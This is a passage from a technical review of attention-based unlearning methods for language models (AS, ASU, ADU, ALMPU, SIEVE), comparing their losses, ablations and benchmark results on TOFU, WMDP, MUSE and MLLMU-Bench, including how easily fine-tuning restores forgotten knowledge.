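Unlike AS, ASU never compares attention weights, so training can use fast attention routines that do not store the full attention matrices. *Unlearning Is Not Just Erasing*, however, uses "ASU" for Tan and colleagues' method, so its scores under that name are not results for Attention Smoothing.

The loss contains no attention weights, so the student's attention need not become flat. The student could lower the probability of "Brussels" by changing its feed-forward layers and still attend to Desmet's name as sharply as before. In their conference poster, Zare Zade and colleagues criticise other methods for suppressing token probabilities while leaving the underlying associations intact, and describe smoothing as acting directly on those associations. Smoothing does act on them directly in the teacher, but the student learns only from output probabilities,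 as under GA and NPO, so the same criticism could apply to Attention Smoothing.

In Zare Zade and colleagues' version for hazardous knowledge, the student can unlearn without changing its attention matrices. The forget loss compares internal vectors instead of output probabilities, using the squared distance between the student's and the smoothed teacher's vectors at layer 7. Only the feed-forward networks of layers 5, 6 and 7 are trained, so the query and key matrices keep their original values throughout the model. Attention weights can still shift from layer 6 onward because the vectors entering those layers change. In one model, accuracy on WMDP's biology questions fell from 64.3% to 32.1%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

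Training the feed-forward layers could in principle alter the stored facts, which AS cannot do because its adapters are on the queries and keys alone. But the student might also keep the facts and learn to imitate the teacher's uncertainty when it recognises a forget-set question. Zare Zade and colleagues measured how flattening affects the teacher but did not measure how the student's attention changed. Comparing the entropy of the student's attention before and after training would show whether it became flatter. Restoring the original attention weights, as in the test for AS, would then show whether any such change caused the forgetting.

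## Suppressing particular attention routes, heads and values

AS lowers the attention that a chosen word receives from every later position, in every head. In *Unlearning Is Not Just Erasing* (August 2026), Chen, Ye and colleagues object that a word can be sensitive in one context and harmless in another, so lowering attention to it everywhere also damages its harmless uses. Their method, Attention Decoupling Unlearning (ADU), weakens only selected links, each from one position to an earlier one in a particular head. Among other methods, ALMPU perturbs the outputs of individual heads, and SIEVE suppresses the values that heads pass on.

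### Innocent uses of a forgotten word

Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of damage in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, though not for any attention-based method. They made Llama-3.2-3B forget the Challenger disaster, then asked unrelated questions that share a word with that topic, such as how deep the Challenger Deep is. The original model answered 70% of them correctly. GradDiff reduced this to 42%, NPO to 58%, and RMU, which disrupts internal vectors, to 56%. When asked which letter in "Challenger" is the first to repeat, the NPO model answered "C" instead of "L".

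The training data partly caused this problem. "Challenger" appeared only in the forget set, so the retain loss did not protect its other meanings. When Peleg and colleagues trained on data that included such questions, GradDiff's average score on all retained questions rose from 24% to 45%, compared with 51% for the original model. NPO's score stayed near 40%. A better retain set might therefore reduce the same problem in AS without changing its losses.

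### How ADU chooses its links

*Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes the pattern that ADU relies on, found when Qwen3-4B-Base solved grade-school maths problems. Some heads mostly attend to the last few words, but reach further back when a new phrase begins. Others repeatedly attend to a few earlier tokens, called anchors. In 87% of trials, forcing the model to write a different token at an anchor changed the rest of the solution more than doing so at a less influential position. ADU uses the same distance formula and 30% cut-off, and much the same two signals, although Chen and colleagues do not cite that paper.

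The first step is to measure how far back each head looks in the original model. With aᵢⱼ as the attention weight that position i gives to position j, the distance is

d = average over i of Σⱼ aᵢⱼ (i − j)

In the earlier example, the head at the word "in" gave 0.68 of its attention to "Desmet", three positions back, and 0.25 to "born", one position back. Weighted by attention, the average distance at that word is about 2.4 positions. Chen and colleagues average this distance over calibration texts, then label the 30% of heads with the shortest distances local and the 30% with the longest global, leaving the other 40% in neither group.

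Next, ADU looks for transitions, the positions where the model reaches back for information before it continues. It averages the attention weights of the local heads and computes

rᵢ = Σⱼ āᵢⱼ(local) · min(i − j, W)

The cap W stops very distant tokens from dominating the sum. A position counts as a transition if the jump |rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁| is among the largest 40% in its text and rᵢ exceeds a threshold. The threshold excludes positions just after a long look back, where r also changes sharply because attention returns to nearby tokens.

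To find anchors, ADU averages the attention that each position receives from later positions in the global heads:

gⱼ = average over later i of āᵢⱼ(global)

An anchor must rank in the top 40% on this score and be on a list of candidate sensitive positions that ADU derives from the forget text. Every combination of a global head, a transition and an earlier anchor forms a link. In "Evelyn Desmet was born in Brussels, Belgium", a link would probably run from "in", where the model is about to write the birthplace, back to "Desmet".

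As printed, the formulas allow anchors only in the text after the prompt, such as the answer to a question. The name in the question "Where was author Evelyn Desmet born?" could not be an anchor, so a global head at "in" could lose its link to the "Desmet" in the answer and attend more to the one in the question. If the answer were just "Brussels", it would contain no earlier anchor, and the example would add nothing to the forget loss. Chen and colleagues expect ADU to work best on longer answers because the pattern of transitions and anchors appears when a model generates many tokens.

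### Training the links away

ADU computes the links once, in the original model, and keeps them fixed. Its forget loss is the average attention weight on the N links of an example:

L_forget = (1/N) Σ aᵢⱼ over the selected links

The full loss adds the ordinary training error on the retain set, L_lm, and a term L_local, which keeps the local heads' attention close to the original on both the forget and the retain set:

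L_ADU = α · L_forget + (1 − α)(L_lm + L_local)

Chen and colleagues set α to 0.3. Neither AS nor ADU uses output probabilities in its forget loss, but AS trains towards a finite target and ADU does not. If the selected links in one row of attention weights have total weight p, the derivative of p with respect to the score of a selected link is aᵢⱼ(1 − p). For a single link, this derivative is 0.22 when the link's weight is 0.68 and about 0.01 when its weight is 0.01. Training therefore slows as a link weakens, and the loss approaches its minimum of 0 only as the score goes to minus infinity. NPO's loss behaves similarly with respect to the probability of the answer.

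The adapters are on the query, key, value and output projections of every layer that contains a global head. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers of 32 heads, 30% of the heads is about 307, or nearly ten per layer on average, so most layers probably have adapters. Adapters on a whole projection can also change heads that ADU did not select, which helps to explain the need for L_local. A similar danger arises in *MAAT* (Yagnik, Gaur and colleagues, 2026), which unlearns by deleting parts of adapters. It deletes only from the feed-forward adapters, because removing more than a little from the attention adapters destroys the model's ability to follow instructions.

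The list of links exists only during training. Afterwards the adapters act on every input, and the model has to distinguish sensitive contexts from innocent ones without the list. ADU's selectivity therefore depends on what the model learned from the retain set, as in AS. Chen and colleagues measure neighbouring knowledge on TOFU, but questions like those about the Challenger Deep would test their claim more directly.

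They also prove a conditional lower bound on how far training reduces the sensitive answer's score. A head's output combines a contribution from the anchors with one from all other tokens. Suppose training moves a share δ of the attention from the anchors to the other tokens, without changing the make-up of either contribution. If the anchors' contribution always supports the sensitive answer more strongly than the other contribution, by at least κ per unit of attention, the answer's score falls by at least κδ. The proof assumes that the anchors carry the fact, which experiments have to establish.

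### Which parts of ADU matter

Chen and colleagues removed one component at a time and measured accuracy on three tests. The WMDP column is the average for biology and cybersecurity, where random guessing would score 25%. MMLU covers general knowledge and GSM8K grade-school maths. The model is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Version | WMDP (lower is better) | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.62 | 68.16 | 67.83 |
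| Full ADU | 27.65 | 62.84 | 58.82 |
| No forget loss | 47.79 | 63.22 | 58.44 |
| No retain loss | 25.68 | 56.32 | 52.10 |
| Heads chosen at random | 34.79 | 59.26 | 55.28 |
| No filter for sensitive anchors | 26.19 | 58.40 | 54.32 |
| No selection of transitions | 32.38 | 60.05 | 55.99 |

When ADU was trained without the forget loss, using only the retain-set error and the preservation of local attention, WMDP accuracy still fell by almost 11 points, about a third of the full method's effect. Some of the hazardous knowledge therefore disappeared as a side effect of ordinary fine-tuning. The same fine-tuning accounts for nearly all the damage to general abilities. MMLU fell by 4.94 points without the forget loss and by 5.32 with it, and GSM8K fell slightly more without it. Suppressing the links thus did little additional damage as long as the retain objective was there to limit it.

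Using random heads achieved 77% of the total reduction in WMDP accuracy, and 65% of the further reduction measured from the version without a forget loss. Overlap may explain part of this, since a random 30% of the heads should include about 30% of the global ones. Choosing global heads improved both forgetting and retention, but suppressing attention to sensitive tokens evidently works in many heads.

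The best support for the original objection comes from removing the filter for sensitive anchors. ADU then also suppresses attention to harmless anchors, and MMLU accuracy falls by another 4.4 points while WMDP accuracy barely changes. If the cut-off is below 40%, ADU misses sensitive links. If it is above 40%, ADU includes harmless anchors and damages other knowledge.

### Removing and restoring the links directly

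The ablations do not show that the chosen links carry the hazardous knowledge, because training can change much else besides. Chen and colleagues therefore intervened on the links themselves. A link's contribution to its head's output is aᵢⱼvⱼ, the attention weight times the value vector at position j. They removed these contributions from the original model and let it compute everything that follows. In the opposite test, they inserted the original model's contributions into the ADU model. As a control, they did the same with equally many random links:

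| Model | WMDP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.62 | 68.16 |
| Original, selected links removed | 36.37 | 67.58 |
| Original, random links removed | 57.09 | 67.52 |
| ADU | 27.65 | 62.84 |
| ADU, selected links restored | 47.23 | 63.37 |
| ADU, random links restored | 28.82 | 61.64 |

ADU lowers WMDP accuracy by 30.97 points. Removing the selected links from the original model lowers it by 22.25 points, or 72% of that drop, and restoring them in the ADU model recovers 19.58 points, or 63%. For random links, removal accounts for 5% of the drop and restoration recovers 4%. The selected links therefore account for most of the drop, but other changes from training keep accuracy 11 points below the original even after the links are restored.

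Most of those 11 points probably come from the retain training. The ADU model with its links restored scores 47.23 on WMDP and 63.37 on MMLU, almost the same as the version trained without the forget loss (47.79 and 63.22). Restoring the links therefore seems to undo nearly all of the forget loss's effect. This is stronger evidence for the ADU paper's explanation of how the method works than the 63% figure alone, although the comparison involves two separately trained models.

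Direct removal lowered the MMLU score by only 0.58 points, compared with 5.32 for training. It seems to be a much less damaging way to forget, but someone would have to identify the links again for each input, including which tokens are sensitive. The drop may also be small because the procedure finds few links in an MMLU question. The paper's main text does not explain how the procedure selects links in multiple-choice questions, where a single-letter answer leaves little text in which to find transitions or anchors.

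The meaning of "removed" is also unclear. The text describes deleting the contributions, but the formula for the same test replaces them with the ADU model's. If ADU's training has reduced these links almost to zero, the two procedures should give similar results. Otherwise, deletion overstates how much of the forgetting is due to the links.

The recovery to 47.23 also does not prove that the ADU model still contains the knowledge, because the inserted contributions come from the original model and may supply the information themselves. Similarly, in Kim and colleagues' experiment, a grafted vector let a model answer questions about authors it had never been trained on. A better reason to expect the knowledge to survive is that ADU freezes the feed-forward weights.

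### ALMPU: using heads to resist fine-tuning

Tian and Zhou, in *A Robust Unlearning Method with Adaptive Knowledge Guidance and Memory Preservation*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, are concerned with what happens after unlearning, when someone fine-tunes the model again. Their method, Adaptive Localized Memory Perturbation Unlearning (ALMPU), extends RMU, whose forget loss pushes the model's internal vectors on forget-set text towards a random vector c:

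L_RMU = ‖h(x_forget) − c‖²

Here h is the vector at one chosen layer. A second term keeps the vectors on retained text close to the original ones. ALMPU adds a search for the heads most relevant to the hazardous text. With all the model's weights frozen, it multiplies each entry of a head's output z by a trainable factor:

z ← (1 + A) ⊙ z

It trains these factors to predict the forget-set text better, with a penalty that keeps most of them near zero, and selects the heads with the largest factors. Adjusting these heads would help the model most on hazardous text, so later fine-tuning may act on them, but they are not necessarily the heads that carry the knowledge now. In Zephyr-7B, the selected heads were concentrated in layers 5 to 9, close to layers 3 to 8, where Zare Zade and colleagues found that smoothing attention had the greatest effect on another model.

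Unlearning then alternates between two stages. The first updates the model's weights with the RMU losses. In the second, ALMPU keeps the weights fixed, adds a small vector δ to the output of each selected head, and trains δ to restore the original model's predictions on the forget set. Training against this simulated attack should teach the model to forget in a way that such small changes cannot reverse.

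However, the training as printed could not have that effect. The first stage updates the weights without using the perturbations, and the second doesn't change the weights, so they would end up the same as under RMU. The results differ from RMU's, so the code presumably keeps the perturbations active during the first stage.

Tian and Zhou measure unlearning as 100% minus accuracy on WMDP's biology questions. The original model scores 35.4 and random guessing would give 75. They then fine-tuned each unlearned model on a few samples of the forget-set text:

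| Samples | GA | NPO | RMU | ALMPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.1 | 70.0 | 70.9 | 70.1 |
| 5 | 46.5 | 52.5 | 59.2 | 70.9 |
| 10 | 39.2 | 47.0 | 51.6 | 66.7 |
| 20 | 38.3 | 40.0 | 38.2 | 54.6 |
| 50 | 36.4 | 36.0 | 36.1 | 42.2 |

After ten samples, the RMU model had regained 54% of its lost accuracy and the ALMPU model only 10%. After 50, the figures were 98% and 80%. ALMPU slows recovery considerably, but 50 samples still undo most of the unlearning. An attacker might need even fewer samples in a different format. Tian and Zhou note that RMU held up better in their tests, which used raw text, than in earlier tests with multiple-choice material.

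Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text unrelated to the hazardous material lowered NPO's score to 58.2 after ten samples and to 39.8 after 500. ALMPU still scored 68.1 after 500 samples, but plain RMU scored 68.5. Perturbing the heads therefore has an advantage over plain RMU only when the attacker has relevant text.

The choice of heads also matters less than the method's design suggests. Perturbing all the heads gave a score of 43.1 after 50 samples, slightly better than the 42.2 for the selected heads, while perturbing a random quarter of them gave 38.2. Selecting heads did improve the initial unlearning, which scored 70.1 with the selected heads and 63.9 with all of them. Tian and Zhou report no test of general abilities, so it is not clear how either choice affects them.

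They also used the logit lens, which reads the model's predictions from each intermediate layer. After NPO, accuracy was noticeably above chance in the middle layers, while after RMU and ALMPU it stayed near chance in almost every layer. Yet 15 samples were enough to bring the RMU model's score back to 37.6. Evidently, knowledge that the logit lens doesn't detect can still be very easy to restore.

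### SIEVE: suppressing what attention carries

Goh and colleagues' SIEVE (October 2026) puts adapters on the value projections of vision-language models and addresses an especially difficult form of the problem of innocent uses. They divide the facts about each person in MLLMU-Bench, a set of invented and celebrity profiles with pictures, into those the model should forget (birthplace, occupation, date of birth, salary, residence and medical details) and those it should keep (hobbies, education and pets). The model therefore has to answer some questions about a face but not others.

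The value part of SIEVE's forget loss is the squared length of the value vectors on forget examples, averaged over layers:

L_erase = (1/number of layers) Σ ‖V(x_forget)‖²

On retained examples, a matching term holds the values close to those of the original model:

L_preserve = (1/number of layers) Σ ‖V(x_retain) − V_original(x_retain)‖²

SIEVE combines L_erase with gradient ascent on the forget-set text, and L_preserve with ordinary training on the retained answers. All four terms have equal weight. In each of four epochs, it trains on the forget examples first and then on the retained examples.

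Halving the value vector at one position halves that position's contribution to a head's output without increasing attention to other positions. This avoids the side effect that the softmax causes in AS and ADU. But L_erase applies to every position, including function words and the image, and relies on the retained examples to make unlearning selective.

Those examples can help only to a limited extent, because the vector at a position does not depend on later tokens. If the picture comes before the question, its value vectors are the same whether the question is about a birthplace or a hobby. L_erase pulls these vectors towards zero, while L_preserve pulls them towards their original values. The model can satisfy both losses only at the positions of the question and the answer.

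SIEVE relies on L_preserve to protect the knowledge it should keep. When L_preserve was removed in LLaVA-1.5-7B, with pictures in the prompt, multiple-choice accuracy on forgotten details fell further, from 20.1% to 15.3%, but accuracy also fell from 39.2% to 18.5% on retained details and from 43.9% to 10.1% on celebrities. The original model scored 43.8% on retained details and 46.2% on celebrities.

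Goh and colleagues also tried suppressing the keys instead of the values. If every key on an example became zero, all attention scores would be equal and each head would average over all the positions it can see, which is also what ASU's smoothing would do at an infinite temperature. Key suppression reduced accuracy on forgotten details to 21.1%, almost the same as value suppression, but it did more damage elsewhere. The damage was especially large on fill-in-the-blank questions about retained details, where accuracy fell from 29.6% to 5.5%, compared with 28.0% under value suppression. This favours suppressing values, at least in this model, though both versions also include gradient ascent.

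Another argument for suppressing values instead of keys is that suppressing keys leaves the content in place. Someone who can edit the model's attention weights could direct attention back to that content, whereas no attention pattern can recover a value vector that is zero. A case study illustrates this attack but is not presented as proof of robustness. The evidence that SIEVE leaves attention nearly unchanged is also limited, since it consists of heatmaps from the last two layers.

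When Goh and colleagues reworded the questions and altered the faces, most of the forgetting disappeared in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The model correctly answered 44.4% of the questions about forgotten details, compared with 50.2% before unlearning. More of the forgetting remained in Qwen2-VL-7B, where accuracy on the same kind of test fell from 45.6% before unlearning to 28.0% after it. In the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B, unlearning reduced multiple-choice accuracy on retained details from 55.4% to 31.0%, while fill-in-the-blank accuracy stayed at 34.7%.

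### What each method changes

The attention-based methods differ both in what the forget loss measures and in where it applies:

| Method | What the forget loss acts on | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| AS | Attention weights on chosen tokens | All heads and layers |
| ASU | Output probabilities, compared with a smoothed teacher | All answer tokens |
| ADU | Attention weights on selected links | Global heads |
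| ALMPU | Internal vectors, with perturbed heads | One layer for the loss, selected heads for the perturbations |
| SIEVE | Value vectors and the probability of the text | All layers and positions |

ADU has the most selective forget loss, but its adapters can change nearly every attention layer. SIEVE trains a smaller part of each layer, the value projection, but applies its loss everywhere.

Even a perfectly targeted edit to attention can leave traces of what a model memorised. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) describes a small transformer that recalled one planted sentence with a probability of 1. Editing only the responsible head, one of 32, reduced the probability to 0.00013. A probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal vectors, still detected the memorised sentence with perfect accuracy.

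*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence for editing the feed-forward layers instead. Guo and colleagues replaced facts about athletes with false ones in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. They changed either the feed-forward layers that look up the fact or the components that most affect the output, which include the heads that extract it. Edits to the lookup layers held up better when the questions became multiple-choice. These edits also resisted relearning better when the models were retrained on half of the edited facts and tested on the other half. Guo and colleagues reason that an attacker can find another way to extract a fact as long as it is still present in the model's internal vectors.

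ADU is open to this criticism because it blocks the route to a fact without editing the lookup layers. Chen and colleagues tested it with six attacks, all of which change the prompt or the sampling. Fine-tuning the ADU model on a few samples of the forget set, as Tian and Zhou did with ALMPU, would show how easily the model can relearn the route or learn another.

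## Head-to-head results in the methods' own papers

The papers that introduced AS, ASU and ADU all report a better balance of forgetting and retention than with GA or NPO. The size of the advantage depends a good deal on which retain loss is used with GA or NPO and how carefully the authors tuned these methods.

### AS on TOFU

Tan and colleagues divided TOFU's 200 invented authors into two halves. They drew the authors to forget from one half and used the other to test neighbouring knowledge. Questions about real authors and world facts tested general knowledge. Every method trained only adapters on the same Llama-2-7B model, and those with a retain loss used as many retained examples as forgotten ones. With five authors to forget (100 questions), the scores were:

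| Method | ROUGE-L, forgotten answers | Accuracy, neighbouring knowledge | Accuracy, general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| GA | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| GA + cross-entropy | 0.15 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| GA + KL | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| NPO | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| NPO + cross-entropy | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| NPO + KL | 0.26 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| AS | 0.16 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

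AS includes a retain loss, so comparing it with GA alone would be unfair. Adding cross-entropy to GA closes 85% of the gap with AS in neighbouring accuracy and 73% in general accuracy, leaving AS ahead by 8 and 13 percentage points respectively. GA with cross-entropy forgets to almost the same degree as AS. Cross-entropy helps NPO less, closing 18% of its gap with AS in neighbouring accuracy and 55% in general accuracy.

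The KL results are harder to explain. Wang and colleagues found KL the more promising retain loss, but it barely helped GA. It did help NPO preserve neighbouring knowledge, more than cross-entropy did. Perhaps its weight was too small to restrain GA, whose gradient, unlike NPO's, doesn't shrink as the model forgets.

AS also scored 6 points higher on neighbouring knowledge than the model did before unlearning. In *Forget What Comes Next*, Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026) saw NPO exceed the original model's utility on TOFU and traced this to fine-tuning on retained answers that are also in the utility test. AS doesn't train on answers, so its gain must have another cause, possibly the extra attention that its retain loss gives to important words.

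Tan and colleagues also compared AS with IHL and ULD. IHL lowers the score of the correct token while favouring a substitute, and ULD subtracts the logits of a small assistant model that has learned the forget set. IHL with cross-entropy came close to AS on neighbouring and general knowledge (0.73 and 0.78), but only because it forgot so little, with a ROUGE-L of 0.52 on the answers it was meant to forget. AS kept the tokens to be forgotten out of the model's top five predictions 97% of the time, about as often as GA, while ULD did so 47% of the time. On Forget Quality, AS scored only 0.17, below NPO's 0.58.

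The advantage of AS was larger with ten authors to forget:

| Method | ROUGE-L, forgotten answers | Accuracy, neighbouring knowledge | Accuracy, general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| GA + cross-entropy | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| NPO | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| NPO + cross-entropy | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| AS | 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.79 |

Here AS leads GA with cross-entropy by 16 points on neighbouring knowledge and 35 on general knowledge. When the model has to forget only one author, AS leads by 18 and 25 points respectively.

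Small differences in these tables mean little, because the tables give one figure per setting and no spread over repeated runs. AS's ROUGE-L on forgotten answers was 0.05 with one author, 0.16 with five and 0.01 with ten, and there is no obvious reason why five should be the hardest to forget. The lead in general knowledge with ten authors is probably too large to be noise.

Tan and colleagues also tested AS after rephrasing the questions, perturbing them or adding noise. ROUGE-L rose from 0.02 to between 0.07 and 0.11, but the forgotten tokens stayed out of the model's 50 most likely predictions at least 92% of the time.

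### Training cost and retained data

In another experiment, Tan and colleagues trained each method until accuracy on the forget set fell to 0.2 or below. They recorded the number of epochs and the performance on neighbouring knowledge:

| Authors to forget | GA + retain loss | NPO + retain loss | AS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 epochs, 0.62 | 23 epochs, 0.41 | 24 epochs, 0.72 |
| 5 | 10 epochs, 0.68 | 10 epochs, 0.55 | 20 epochs, 0.71 |
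| 10 | 5 epochs, 0.59 | 5 epochs, 0.38 | 20 epochs, 0.72 |

They call the training times comparable, but an epoch gets longer as the forget set grows. If each epoch covers the forget set and an equal number of retained examples, AS processed 960 examples with one author, 4,000 with five and 8,000 with ten, while GA processed between 2,000 and 2,240 in each case. AS's training may grow with the forget set because it has to fit a separate attention target for each example. At ten authors, AS needed four times as much training as GA or NPO, though it preserved far more.

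Tan and colleagues' "Forget-10" means forgetting ten authors, whereas TOFU's own "forget10" means forgetting 10% of the authors, or 20.

Zare Zade and colleagues trained ASU for five epochs on TOFU and ten on MUSE. They used two H100 processors for TOFU, while Tan and colleagues used two older A100s. ASU has to run both the student and the smoothed teacher on every forget-set example. NPO requires a similar amount of computation because it also needs predictions from its reference model.

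AS may need less retained data than its competitors. With only 40 retained examples, GA, NPO, IHL and ULD all lost much of their neighbouring and general knowledge, while AS kept most of both. More retained examples helped every method, but the competitors improved mostly on the kind of knowledge the examples covered, so examples about invented authors did little to preserve general facts. AS improved on both kinds. Needing less retained data would be useful to a developer who no longer has most of the original training data.

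### Raw web text

Tan and colleagues also unlearned 32 or 128 passages of TDEC's web text from GPT-Neo models with 125 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. Each method had to lower the extraction likelihood, a measure of how many ten-token sequences of a passage the model still reproduces, to 0.05 or less. They then tested the models on similar web text and on general tasks, including predicting the last word of a passage (LAMBADA) and answering biomedical questions (PubMedQA).

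AS preserved the best combination of the two at every model size. According to the paper's abstract, its accuracy advantage was up to 10% on TDEC, compared with up to 15% on TOFU. In discussing limitations, however, Tan and colleagues describe the TDEC scores only as comparable. The difficulty of choosing tokens in noisy text might explain a smaller lead.

### ASU on TOFU

Zare Zade and colleagues used the chat version of Llama-2-7B. The table gives their results for ten and 20 authors. All the methods use cross-entropy as the retain loss except refusal training, which uses Yuan and colleagues' term for preserving the original answers:

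| Method | Utility, 10 authors | Forget efficacy, 10 authors | Utility, 20 authors | Forget efficacy, 20 authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 75.9 | 3.2 | 75.9 | 3.2 |
| GA | 29.3 | 3.9 | 50.3 | 0.0 |
| NPO | 56.6 | 73.3 | 56.6 | 73.0 |
| Refusal training | 75.2 | 60.9 | 74.2 | 61.3 |
| Maximum entropy | 75.0 | 70.2 | 73.4 | 46.0 |
| ASU | 73.6 | 77.6 | 73.8 | 78.7 |

GA's forget efficacy was zero because the score is a harmonic mean that includes the variety of words in the output, and the GA model repeated a single word. The zero does not mean that the model remembered the 20 authors, since its answers shared almost no words with the true ones and it gave the true answers a probability near zero. Without word variety, the harmonic mean of the published component scores is about 96 for maximum entropy, 95 for GA, 80 for NPO and 79 for ASU. ASU's lead over NPO in forgetting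 on this task therefore comes entirely from its more varied text. On the ten-author task, ASU leads NPO by about 78 to 74 even without word variety.

The stronger evidence for ASU over NPO is that the model retained more with ASU. After forgetting 20 authors, it gave correct answers about the remaining authors an average token probability of 86% with ASU and 33% with NPO.

Maximum entropy is a stronger competitor to ASU than its forget efficacy suggests. On the 20-author task, it had almost the same utility as ASU and gave retained answers a higher probability (95%). It also left much less of the forgotten answers, with a ROUGE-L of 4% compared with 35% for ASU, although ROUGE-L also counts harmless words that a fluent wrong answer shares with the true one. A developer who only cares about removing the fact might therefore prefer maximum entropy, while ASU is better if the model also has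 to write a readable reply.

The ranking was similar on Llama-3.1-8B, where Zare Zade and colleagues used the KL retain loss. With 20 authors to forget, ASU scored 71.8 for utility and 77.0 for forget efficacy, compared with 65.5 and 57.5 for NPO. With ten authors, ASU and maximum entropy were nearly tied, with the two scores averaging 72.9 for ASU and 72.7 for maximum entropy.

On Llama-2, combining ASU with refusal training worked better than either method alone. On the 20-author task, the combination raised utility to 75.6 and forget efficacy to 86.9.

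### Real people

TOFU's authors enter a model through a short fine-tuning run, whereas knowledge of real people usually comes from pretraining. Zare Zade and colleagues therefore chose a small group of people whom Llama-3-8B-Instruct knew well, made the model forget them, and measured utility on questions about comparable people. They also tested grade-school maths with GSM8K:

| Method | Utility | Forget efficacy | GSM8K |
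|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 61.4 | 36.8 | 75.5 |
| GA + cross-entropy | 21.8 | 65.7 | 27.1 |
| NPO + KL | 27.3 | 72.1 | 67.1 |
| DPO + KL | 3.3 | 83.5 | 72.2 |
| Refusal training with answer preservation | 52.8 | 78.0 | 73.2 |
| ASU + cross-entropy | 54.1 | 77.0 | 63.9 |
| ASU + KL | 55.8 | 79.6 | 68.8 |

In the paper's table, DPO has a higher forget efficacy than ASU with KL (83.5 against 79.6), contrary to the paper's claim that ASU with KL beats every baseline on both utility and forgetting. But the DPO model gets that score by refusing almost every question, including those about people it was not meant to forget, so ASU does offer the better balance.

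ASU leads refusal training by only 3 points in utility and 1.6 in forget efficacy, and refusal training did less damage to mathematical ability. ASU lost 6.7 points on GSM8K with KL and 11.6 with cross-entropy. This may be because the student's attention became slightly flatter on all text, which would hurt performance on problems that require copying numbers exactly. The KL version lost little general knowledge, with its MMLU score falling from 63.8 to 62.9.

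### News, books and hazardous knowledge

MUSE supplies a retrained model for comparison, so it can reveal both too little forgetting and too much. These are Zare Zade and colleagues' results for BBC news articles on Llama-2-7B, with KL as the retain loss:

| Model | Verbatim recall, forgotten articles | Facts recalled, forgotten articles | Facts recalled, retained articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.9 | 64.4 | 55.5 |
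| Retrained | 20.2 | 32.8 | 56.0 |
| NPO | 33.0 | 56.2 | 49.3 |
| SimNPO | 43.8 | 60.7 | 52.0 |
| ASU | 8.8 | 46.8 | 52.2 |

After unlearning with ASU, the model reproduces less of the articles' wording than a retrained model that never saw them, but it still recalls more of their facts. ASU removes 56% of the difference in factual recall between the original and retrained models, compared with 26% for NPO. This would satisfy someone who wants to stop verbatim copying, but not someone who wants the content removed. On MUSE's test for signs of training on the text, where a retrained model scores 0, ASU overshot to 59.6 while NPO remained at −85.7.

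ASU kept 94% of the original score on retained articles, but it still answered questions about the forgotten articles much better than a retrained model. Shkabrii and colleagues' results suggest that further forgetting might have reduced its utility. They tested seven other methods, none of them attention-based, on the same articles. Every one lost at least a third of its utility before it answered questions about the forgotten articles as poorly as a retrained model.

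ASU came closer to the retrained model on the Harry Potter books. With KL, its factual recall was 28.6, compared with 30.3 for the retrained model and 36.7 for NPO. Its verbatim recall was again below the retrained model's (5.3 against 14.4), and it lost some of the knowledge it was meant to keep, scoring 62.5 against 68.7.

Zare Zade and colleagues compared RMU with the version of ASU that matches internal vectors, using the hazardous knowledge in WMDP, and the two were about equal. On Zephyr-7B, accuracy on the cybersecurity questions fell from 44.8% to 31.7% with ASU and to 28.2% with RMU, while MMLU accuracy was 57.5% with ASU and 57.0% with RMU. On Mistral-7B, ASU did slightly better than RMU on cybersecurity and slightly worse on biology. The comparison did not include NPO.

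### ADU, and a second method called "ASU"

In the tables of *Unlearning Is Not Just Erasing*, "ASU" stands for Attention Shift Unlearning, which is Tan and colleagues' AS. None of the three papers compares AS with Attention Smoothing.

With the label corrected, the WMDP results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are as follows. Lower is better for biology and cybersecurity, where guessing would give 25%:

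| Method | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9 | 45.4 | 68.2 | 67.8 |
| NPO + KL | 56.4 | 34.3 | 52.4 | 53.6 |
| RMU | 39.6 | 31.8 | 53.4 | 52.6 |
| AS | 34.5 | 33.2 | 58.6 | 57.2 |
| ALTER | 29.7 | 30.8 | 60.1 | 57.6 |
| ADU | 27.3 | 28.0 | 62.8 | 58.8 |

ADU has the best result in every column, and AS does much better than NPO. But ALTER, which selects tokens by entropy, also beats AS in every column, so a method does not do better just because it changes attention. On the larger Qwen3-14B, AS made the model forget more than ALTER did. ADU again made it forget the most, reducing biology accuracy from 76.1% to 29.4% and cybersecurity accuracy from 51.0% to 29.1%. After ADU, the model still scored 73.3% on GSM8K, compared with 71.5% after AS and 63.5% after NPO.

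ADU's margin over AS was small on TOFU when 10% of the authors were to be forgotten. ROUGE-L on forgotten answers was 0.11 for ADU, 0.16 for AS and 0.31 for NPO with KL, and neighbouring accuracy was 70.8%, 69.6% and 62.2%. AS led NPO with KL by 7 points on neighbouring knowledge in this test, compared with 21 points in Tan and colleagues' five-author experiment. The lead can therefore vary considerably between experiments, but this doesn't prove that Tan and colleagues overstated it, because the models and forget sets differ.

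On Harry Potter, NPO left less of the original wording than ADU, as measured by BLEU, which counts matching short word sequences. The BLEU score fell from 74.8 to 1.6 with NPO and to 4.8 with ADU. But NPO did more damage to general knowledge, with an MMLU score of 42.7 against ADU's 45.6.

When Chen and colleagues attacked the unlearned models, ADU had the lowest accuracy on WMDP, but role-play and similar prompt changes raised AS's accuracy less than ADU's.

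### Repeated requests

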